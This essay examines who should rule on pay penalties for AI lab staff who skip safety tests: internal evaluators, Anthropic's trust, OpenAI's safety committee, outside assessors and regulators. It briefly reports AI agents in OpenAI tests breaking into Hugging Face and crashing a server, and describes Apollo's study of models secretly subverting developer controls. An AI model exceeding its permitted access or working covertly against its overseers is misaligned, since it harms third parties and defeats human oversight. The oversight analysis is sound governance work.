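Labs generally pay risk evaluators, the people who judge whether a model is safe enough to release, partly in shares, so an evaluator can lose money by giving a warning. If an evaluator holds $10 million of shares and a warning delays a release, causing the share price to fall by 5%, the evaluator loses $500,000. The simplest remedy is to pay evaluators entirely in cash.

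The same conflict would affect safety staff who ruled on pay penalties. In the launch-date case, a finding that executives had set a reckless schedule might alarm investors, but a finding that one engineer had been careless probably wouldn't.

A reasonable objection to paying evaluators in cash rather than shares is that a warning is more believable when the person giving it stands to lose money by it. An evaluator with $10 million of shares who says a model is dangerous therefore deserves particular attention. Shares also make evaluators ordinary members of the company, and colleagues who see them as having the same stake may accept a costly decision more readily than they would from a separate safety group with nothing to lose.

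Supporters of cash can reply that a lab should act on a good estimate of risk whoever gives it, and that a lab makes decisions badly if its executives listen only to people who have proved their loyalty. This is true, but labs may make decisions that way, so the reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone could accept the point about loyalty and still conclude that the conflict of interest is worse.

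For pay penalties, the argument that shares add credibility holds only when the panel rules against leadership, because its members then risk their own money. Shares make a ruling that clears leadership less believable. If the panel singled out an engineer for blame, the engineer could fairly point out that its members had gained, or at least avoided a loss, by doing so.

If researchers each get $600,000 a year in shares, paying them cash instead would cost $600 million a year for 1,000 staff, but $30 million for 50 evaluators, which a large lab could afford. Existing shares are harder to deal with, because many of Anthropic's employees already have very large stakes and paying them in cash from now on would not remove those stakes. The lab would have to make its evaluators sell their shares, or choose people who had few. Paying evaluators differently could also make it awkward for researchers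 to move in and out of evaluation work.

Banks face a version of this problem. In its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, said banks should pay risk and financial-control staff independently of the business areas they oversee. European Union law has a similar rule and also requires the remuneration committee to directly oversee the pay of senior risk and compliance officers. A compliance officer who checks a trading desk can therefore earn a bonus for good compliance work, but not for the desk's profits.

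European law generally requires banks to pay at least half of senior control staff's bonuses in shares or similar instruments, unless the sums are small. This makes sense at a large bank with many businesses, where one trading desk may have little effect on the share price. A frontier lab earns most of its money from a few models, so the value of an evaluator's shares depends heavily on the models they evaluate. To get the same independence, a lab would have to go further than banks do and pay its evaluators mostly in cash. It could copy the European rule on oversight more directly, by having the remuneration committee set the pay of safety staff who rule on penalties, so that an executive under investigation couldn't cut the investigator's bonus.

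### The cost to safety teams

Safety staff depend on colleagues to tell them about mistakes. The engineer in the launch-date case might regret dropping the test and mention it to someone on the safety team the next morning, while there was still time to run it. If that team could take $1 million of the engineer's shares, the engineer would have a strong reason to keep quiet.

Anthropic's route for informal questions would be especially vulnerable. The company should want employees to ask whether skipping a test would break the rules. But if an employee asks and then skips the test, the question becomes evidence that they knew about the risk. After one such case, other employees might stop asking.

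The US Federal Aviation Administration ran into this difficulty in the 1970s, when it wanted pilots to report dangerous mistakes but was also the agency that punished pilots for them. It arranged for NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports and remove the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime.

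An AI lab could offer similar protection to employees who promptly report their own mistakes. It could also have the safety team explain the technical evidence and leave the ruling to compliance staff. Compliance staff would probably have less trust to lose, because colleagues already expect them to enforce rules. But few of them could judge whether the engineer's test would have caught the fault, and they too work for the executives whose launch date might have contributed to the failure.

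## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as the deciding body

Unlike safety and compliance staff, most members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) don't work for the executives they might have to judge. Both bodies exist to protect a public mission from the pressure to make money. Neither appears to have authority over an individual employee's pay.

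The best argument for letting these bodies decide pay penalties is that some of their members have no financial reason to avoid blaming leadership. A director or safety evaluator who owns shares could lose money by ruling that executives had set a reckless schedule. LTBT trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, so they would not gain or lose money whichever way they ruled.

Pay penalties also fit the trust's purpose quite well. In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic wrote, as an example, that trustees could ensure leadership had an incentive to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, rather than prioritize being first to market above everything else. Anthropic didn't mention pay, but a penalty for rushing a launch is an incentive of this kind.

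A mission is less useful for deciding a particular case. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic's structure gives it wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Trustees who knew only that they should serve humanity could justify taking 5% of the engineer's shares, or all of them. Either body would need written rules on what counts as a failure and how large the penalty should be.

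### The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has five seats, one of them vacant in late October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
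- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

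Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Only Shah remains from the original five.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which is short for someone who may have to rule against a chief executive. If leadership controlled reappointment, a trustee might soften a ruling to keep the seat. The other trustees control it instead, so leadership would need their support to block a reappointment. The drawback is that nobody outside the trust can easily replace a trustee who does the job badly.

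None of the four is known primarily for work in AI. The first group included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems behave as intended. Nobody on the October list has a similar background. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

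That criticism matters less for pay penalties than it would for decisions about models. The trustees would need an expert to tell them whether the engineer's missing test would have caught the fault. But they would also have to decide whether the manager's message amounted to an order and how far the executives above were to blame. People who have run large institutions should be fairly good at that. Bernanke has some directly relevant experience, because he chaired the Federal Reserve in 2010 when it and other regulators issued guidance on how banks should adjust bonuses for risk.

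Time would be harder to find, because Shah and Fontaine run organisations and Stubbs is a working scientist. If there were one case a year for every hundred employees, four part-time trustees would have to hear about one a week. They could perhaps manage two or three cases a year against senior people if somebody else gathered the evidence.

A trustee can have no financial stake in Anthropic and still be paid for their time. If trustees began to hear cases, they would work longer hours and could reasonably expect more pay, presumably from Anthropic. The company could reduce the risk that this money would influence their decisions by fixing the fee in advance and publishing it.

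### What the trust could do about a pay penalty

The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which has no economic value and no expiry date. The share lets the trustees elect and remove the directors in four of the board's seven seats. The trust must fill all four for its appointees to hold a majority of the seats, and in early October it had filled only three.

According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic states in its prospectus that the trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. They influence the company mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

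In the launch-date case, then, the trustees would have no vote on whether the engineer forfeits the $1 million, and they might never hear about it. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the Class T share gives them advance notice only of some important board actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation, and one engineer's forfeiture wouldn't have that effect.

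If the trustees heard about the case anyway and concluded that the board had punished the engineer to protect the executives, they could advise the directors to reconsider. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace those they had elected. That would be a drastic response to a dispute over one employee's shares. It would also set a bad precedent, because directors who expected to lose their seats over an unwelcome ruling would take the trustees' wishes into account when judging cases.

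The trustees can better influence penalties through their choice of directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The trust elected both. The board could pass a resolution letting this committee decide pay penalties, and the engineer's case would then go to two directors whom the founders can't vote out.

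The arrangement would have some weaknesses. Two people can deadlock. Directors, unlike trustees, may own Anthropic shares. Leadership might also influence who joins the committee, because Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominating and governance committee. (KSL attributes the exemption to the trust's power over the board, not to the founders' votes.) At many companies, the nominating committee recommends members for the board's other committees. If Anthropic follows that practice, its president could help choose the people who might one day rule on her pay.

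Anthropic could go further by widening the trust's powers. Its share awards are contracts, and a contract can name an outsider to settle disputes, as many do through arbitration clauses. New awards could therefore give the trustees the final decision on any pay penalty.

Letting the trustees rule would give the decision to people with no stake in the result, but it could weaken the trust in its present job. Trustees who had upheld the engineer's forfeiture would find it awkward to criticise the directors who imposed it. They might also be less attentive to the engineer than an arbitrator would be. The LTBT is a purpose trust, so its trustees manage it to advance Anthropic's public mission rather than to benefit particular people. The contract would have to add a duty to treat the employee fairly.

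### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic has five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
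| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

Issuing more stock can't dilute the founders' 50.1% voting share. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. Lichtenberg reports that the share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the holding company.

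The founders can't vote on the trust's own directors, so unless they changed or overruled the trust, they couldn't remove Narasimhan and Liddell for cutting a founder's pay.

Anthropic's original design for the trust included "failsafe" provisions that let sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained more seats, but Anthropic gave no figures in its 2023 announcement. It described the trust as an experiment and said that it expected most changes to have the trustees' agreement.

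Critics thought this might leave the trust with no real power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops did not find the override in the company's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other share classes. From this, loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public.

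The stock exchange listing brought in employees as a new group of voters. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan to give employees a special class of stock, which became Class E, to act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. On the cover of the prospectus, Anthropic says only that Class E holders may vote on "certain limited matters," which Popular AI describes as specified protections. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they vote together.

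On that reading, neither the founders nor the employees can overrule the trust on their own, but together they include almost everyone whose pay a penalty scheme would cover. If the trust decided penalties, the people it might penalize could join together to take away its power.

The employees' vote is a check on the founders as well as on the trust. To get rid of a trust that had penalized one of them, the founders would need to persuade a large number of staff, who would presumably ask why. An engineer facing a penalty has only a tiny share of the vote. Most employees will never face a penalty, and many own shares that would lose value after a serious accident, so they have some reason to want careless colleagues penalized.

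The danger would be greatest if staff and leadership united against a decision. They might do so over a penalty on a popular founder, or a series of rulings that made employees feel their own shares were at risk. Stokel-Walker recalls that OpenAI's staff revolted in November 2023 when the board dismissed Sam Altman, so employees will sometimes side with their chief executive against the people overseeing him.

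The severity of the problem depends on which changes need the employees' votes and how many employees must agree. Requiring 80% of them to consent would protect the trust much better than requiring a simple majority. Anthropic could also exempt cases already under way from any change to the trust. Employees could then still vote to replace a bad system, but their vote couldn't protect a colleague whose case had already begun.

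The balance of power will shift if the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share has lapsed. The directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. These terms should make them somewhat more secure when they decide a powerful executive's pay.

### The powers of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The SSC has more direct power than the trust. It is a committee of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the company that builds and sells the models. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about how this control would work. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded them in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced a similar list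 the next day.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest." This restriction is unusual because directors normally have to look after the stockholders' money.

The SSC can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security decisions. The SSC's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get.

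The committee has used these powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that criticized the restructuring, calls this testimony encouraging in its review of OpenAI's compliance, though the dates and reasons for the delays remain private.

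### Whether "safety and security" includes an employee's pay

The SSC oversees OpenAI's safety and security "processes and practices" in model development and deployment. Read broadly, those practices include how the company treats people who skip tests. If engineers keep skipping tests to meet launch dates and face no consequences, the SSC might require OpenAI to introduce pay penalties, or refuse to approve a release until it does.

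A ruling on one engineer's pay is harder to fit within the SSC's powers. The SSC can order measures that reduce risk, but taking $1 million from an engineer after the harm has happened doesn't make the released model any safer. It might deter other engineers, though that is true of almost any punishment. The memorandum also requires the company to have a separate Compensation Committee made up only of independent directors, which suggests that pay decisions belong there. So the SSC could plausibly insist that OpenAI have a penalty scheme, but it probably couldn't rule that a particular engineer should lose 25%.

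OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the contract that defines the committee's right of approval. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never publicly explained what it means by "safety and security". The nonprofit could also expand the SSC's authority to include pay. It would have to give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change, so at least one outsider would know.

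If a pay penalty counted as a safety issue, the mission-only rule would apply to the Compensation Committee as well. This would help in a case against leadership, because the directors couldn't spare a chief executive to avoid alarming investors. But the engineer's interest in keeping the shares also seems to be one of the "other interests" that directors must ignore. The directors could reply that unfair penalties would harm the mission, since staff would start to hide their mistakes. Fairness would then matter only insofar as it served the mission, and an engineer with $1 million at stake would probably want firmer protection.

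Even without wider powers, the SSC's chair, Kolter, could play a minor part in a penalty case. He has the right to observe the Compensation Committee's meetings, so he could listen to its discussion of the engineer and report to the SSC, but he would have no vote.

### The members of the committee and their ties to the company

In September 2024, OpenAI made the SSC independent of management and named four members: Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Kolter was still chair in September 2026, but the other members may have changed.

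Those four would have been better equipped than the LTBT's trustees to decide a technical case. Kolter studies how machine-learning systems fail, Nakasone knows security, and a former general counsel should know how to run a fair hearing. But only Kolter was clearly separate from the company. In its September review, Not For Private Gain found that every other director of the nonprofit also sat on the company's board. The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit's board, so all its members except Kolter, its chair, must also have been supervising the company's executives.

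In the launch-date case, this could put directors in the same position as Wells Fargo's board, which investigated events that had happened under its own oversight. A director who raised no objection when the chief executive presented the launch schedule to the company's board might later have to decide, as a member of the SSC, whether that schedule was reckless, and would be more comfortable blaming the engineer.

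OpenAI can reasonably reply that the mission-only rule binds these directors on both boards, so their second seat gives them no competing duty on safety. The California Attorney General also required yearly training on what they owe to each board, and directors who serve on both know the business better than outsiders would. But a duty to ignore money is hard to enforce, because directors can nearly always give a mission-related reason for a decision that also protects the share price. The rule also doesn't address a director's wish to avoid embarrassment.

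Some directors also have business connections with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website. Not For Private Gain says a majority of the directors have ties that could affect their judgment. It isn't clear whether a customer would favor a penalty. A bank that depends on OpenAI's models might want to avoid a scandal, but it might also want whoever shipped a faulty model to be penalized.

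The overlap should have shrunk a little by now, because the agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. The two men appointed in July, who joined both boards, didn't count. Paul Christiano, the former LTBT trustee, received an appointment at OpenAI in September. If he sits only on the nonprofit's board, he meets the requirement, and adding him to the SSC would give the committee a second member with deep knowledge of AI and no duties to the company. Members who sit on both boards could still outvote those two.

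### Staff, compliance and the committee's own part in a failure

A penalty case needs someone to read the messages, interview the engineer and the manager, and write up what happened. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the SSC's members are part-time directors. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit in court as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety.

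The nonprofit's board could end the SSC's shortage of staff whenever it chose. The company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, at no charge, and the nonprofit's board decides if the two disagree. The Delaware Department of Justice lists access to the company's employees and models among the commitments. But the nonprofit's board would be demanding staff from a company board with nearly the same members. Investigators borrowed from the company would also have to return to working for the executives they had investigated, so the SSC would do better to hire its own for penalty cases.

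Not For Private Gain reviewed the agreements point by point and rated OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, but potentially noncompliant on the mission-only rule and on resources for the nonprofit. It could not confirm whether the Compensation Committee existed or who served on it. This gap is significant because that committee would probably decide senior executives' pay.

The rating on the mission-only rule has the weakest support of these. The coalition based it on safety incidents, chiefly the July break-in at Hugging Face. Incidents are weak evidence about whether the directors followed the rule, because they could have considered only the mission and still judged badly. The finding about staff is stronger, because OpenAI could easily rebut it by naming the committee's staff.

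The Hugging Face break-in also shows a conflict the SSC would face as a judge. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests but advised that stopping the test "was not required." On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. OpenAI has since said the SSC is overseeing the investigation. Not For Private Gain notes that nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about the earlier warning signs.

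If the SSC did not know, it could judge the responders' advice with a fairly open mind. If it knew and let the tests continue, it would have a motive to blame the responders. It would have a similar motive in the launch-date case, because a committee that can halt any release is partly responsible for each one it allows, so a finding that the model should never have been released would also be a finding against the SSC. The LTBT's trustees have less to defend because they don't approve models, although they choose most of the directors who supervise the people who do.

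A conflicted member usually steps aside, which works when one member has a personal connection to the case. But if the whole committee had reviewed the engineer's model before its release, every member would have to step aside, and OpenAI would need someone else to decide.

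## Outside auditors and evaluators as the deciding body

If every member of OpenAI's SSC had to step aside from the launch-date case, the company could ask an outsider to decide it. Outside auditors check a company's practices against a standard, and outside evaluators test its AI models and safeguards. Several labs already give such outsiders access, though none appears to have asked them to rule on anyone's pay.

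An outsider has no career at the lab and, like the LTBT's trustees, need not have a financial stake in it. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the people who assess its models shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

An outsider could also apply one standard to several companies. If one lab took 5% of an engineer's unvested shares for dropping a test and another took 50%, staff at the second would have a fair complaint. METR, the nonprofit that examined the Hugging Face break-in, has already compared labs in a similar way. Each company that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave the nonprofit access to its most capable internal models and information about how it monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

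An outsider serving several labs would also gain experience faster than any lab's own committee. If five labs each had three serious cases a year, the outsider would hear fifteen and each committee three. After a few years, the outsider would have a good idea of how often teams skip tests and which excuses tend to be true.

### What outside assessors do at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later the company announced its first embedded assessments, in which outside staff work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

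- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, planned to send six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects: whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke them to, whether they do so during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
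- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities within the access that the two sides agree.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

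Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. That refusal suggests some independence, but an engineer would have good reason to worry about a judge that the lab might later buy.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of one agreement. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. If an assessor on these terms asked for the manager's messages about the launch date, OpenAI could refuse, and the public would learn about the request and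 the refusal but not what the messages said.

OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. A lab with valuable secrets has good reason to do this, but in a penalty case it would let the company veto the people judging it.

Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Other assessors may be paid. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results.

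OpenAI's protocols for the embedded assessments also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which generally make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. Such moves are common in a field this small. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been a founding member of Apollo, according to Korbak and colleagues. An evaluator who hoped to make the same move for a well-paid job at OpenAI might hesitate to blame its executives for a failure. Someone deciding pay penalties would probably need a longer wait than someone reviewing tests, because a single ruling could cost a future boss millions of dollars.

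When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the SSC, or take its concerns to the SSC directly. The direct route would be essential in a penalty case, since an executive under investigation shouldn't decide a dispute about the evidence.

OpenAI has loosened its control over what assessors publish. In 2025 it reviewed and approved their publications before release, and its sample contract made even the terms of the agreement confidential. Transluce now has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can still see it in advance and request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that remain internal. The SSC will receive the full version. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI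 also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay makes sense for a security hole that hackers could use, but much less sense for a finding about who ordered a launch.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule would cause more trouble in a penalty case. If the engineer told Apollo that the manager had ordered the test dropped, and there was no written record of the order, OpenAI would have to confirm the engineer's defence before Apollo could publish it. If the company refused, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the findings, but the engineer's account would stay private.

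### Whether the access matched the promise

Several researchers said the programme fell well short of what Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If Apollo's team is approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

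These limits would be hard to accept in the launch-date case, where the investigator would need to read the team's messages and talk privately with the engineer.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get statements from the company about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and the partners were credible, but he concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

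By early December Apollo was complaining as well. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disputing what the agreement covered less than three weeks after OpenAI announced it. A lab that wanted an outsider to decide penalties would have to settle the outsider's right to evidence before any case arose.

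### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's terms seem more generous. In October 2026 it began giving a METR team employee-like access, and it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The METR team has six people, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). They have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

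Anthropic can't veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and communications protected by attorney-client privilege, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. The exception for legal communications is ordinary, but it could matter a great deal in a penalty case because companies often have lawyers investigate suspected misconduct. METR might then have to leave out the records that best explained why the engineer dropped the test.

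Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would usually have to step aside.

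Such ties would do more harm in a penalty case than in a test of a model, because the engineer or the manager might be an evaluator's friend. METR could deal with this by excluding people who knew either of them. The charge that METR would go easy on Anthropic is harder to assess. METR has published at least one finding that was awkward for Anthropic, a November report on how much AI was speeding up the company's model development, which added to calls for new regulation. METR also says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so it could probably keep operating without Anthropic's goodwill. But it would still lose its access if Anthropic ended the arrangement.

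### Proposals for required audits

A law could make outside review harder to revoke. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. As they described it in August, the bill would license independent verification organizations, staffed by technical experts outside the labs, to evaluate whether a company's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. They compare these experts to the accountants who audit public companies. They expect a market for verification to draw expertise out of the labs, and think it might eventually make insurance against AI disasters possible. Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

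Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of frontier labs. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and many co-authors proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest involves an audit over a limited period, and the highest requires continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors.

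Both proposals concern companies rather than individual employees. A verification organization might find that a lab's framework let one person cancel a safety test, but it would have no reason to say how much pay that person should lose. Its finding could still help the engineer, because it would record a fault in the company's arrangements that leadership might prefer to leave out.

Private auditors would have few customers, because there are only about five frontier labs. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has suggested that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. A private auditor that lost one lab could lose a fifth of its business, so it would have a strong reason not to offend a lab's chief executive.

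### From judging a model to judging a person

Evaluators have begun to examine companies as well as their models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on its models. A team's habit of skipping tests before a launch would be one example. But finding such a habit is very different from deciding that one member of the team should lose $1 million.

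The evaluators' main difficulty would be keeping the trust of the staff they interview. METR drew on interviews with key employees when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own risks in 2025. If interviews could lead to pay penalties, staff would become guarded, as they would with an internal safety team that had the same power. Some are probably cautious already. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed.

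A lab could reduce this problem by having one organisation assess its models and another decide penalties, and by keeping the two from sharing interviews. But few organisations are qualified, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator that had approved a lab's safeguards before a failure would have the same conflict as the SSC, because it could not blame the safeguards without also blaming itself.

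The evidence also differs from what evaluators usually work with. They can often rerun a test if they doubt the result, but they can't rerun a conversation between an engineer and a manager. In July 2026 METR described how outsiders might investigate an incident in which AI agents had acted against human intent, including the questions they should answer and the access they might need. The purpose was to explain the agents' behaviour. Deciding whether a tired manager's message amounted to an order takes skills closer to an employment lawyer's.

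An evaluator that publicly blamed the engineer could be sued for defamation. A small nonprofit might struggle to pay for its defence even if it won. The lab could promise to cover those costs, but the evaluator would then depend on the lab for protection. American courts generally shield arbitrators from suits over their rulings, so an outsider might face less legal risk by formally deciding the case than by publishing an opinion about it.

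### Certifying, recommending or ruling

An outsider has no power over an employee's pay unless a contract or a law grants it. How much power the lab would have to grant depends on what the outsider is asked to do.

Certifying that a failure occurred would require the least of an outside evaluator. The evaluator could confirm that the lab's policy required the dropped test, that nobody ran it, and that it would probably have caught the fault. This is fairly close to what evaluators do now. If the lab made the evaluator's certificate a condition of any pay penalty, leadership couldn't invent a failure to punish a critic. But it could still choose whom to blame for a real one, unless the certificate also had to cover the launch schedule and who set it.

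If the outsider recommended a penalty, it would have to judge individuals. It might propose that the engineer lose 5% and the manager 25%, using a scale it applied at every lab. The board could reject the proposal, but it would have to give written reasons to the employee and to a body such as the SSC if the lab had promised to do so. Publishing the recommendation would put more pressure on the board, but it would also expose the engineer.

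Only an arbitrator's ruling would bind the lab, and new share awards would have to provide for arbitration. The arbitrator could take technical evidence from METR or Apollo without asking either to decide the case. That would suit the evaluators' skills and let the engineer question their conclusions before someone who had not helped write them.

The work that Apollo, METR and Transluce have publicly agreed to do is closest to certification, but it concerns models, safeguards and company practices. It doesn't show whether they would refuse to recommend penalties or to arbitrate, since the labs may never have asked them to.

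## Regulators and courts as the deciding body

Apollo, METR and Transluce need a lab's consent to work inside it, but a legislature can give a regulator access without that consent. In the launch-date case, a regulator could demand the manager's messages and question the executives who set the schedule. It would apply rules it had published in advance, and the engineer could challenge its decision in court.

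A regulator also doesn't depend on any one lab's goodwill for its budget. Many financial regulators are funded by fees from the firms they supervise, but a firm can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a ruling. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices the conduct of financial firms and their staff, passes the fines it collects to the Treasury after deducting its enforcement costs. It therefore has little of the financial motive to impose fines that the college of physicians had in Bonham's Case.

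A regulator's fine isn't quite a pay penalty. If a regulator fined the engineer $1 million, the engineer would owe that money to the government but keep the shares, unless the lab also cancelled them. To cut the pay itself, a regulator needs a specific legal power. Congress gave the SEC a narrow one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. When misconduct forces a company to restate its accounts, the SEC can sue the chief executive and chief financial officer to make them repay a year's bonuses and share-sale profits to the company.

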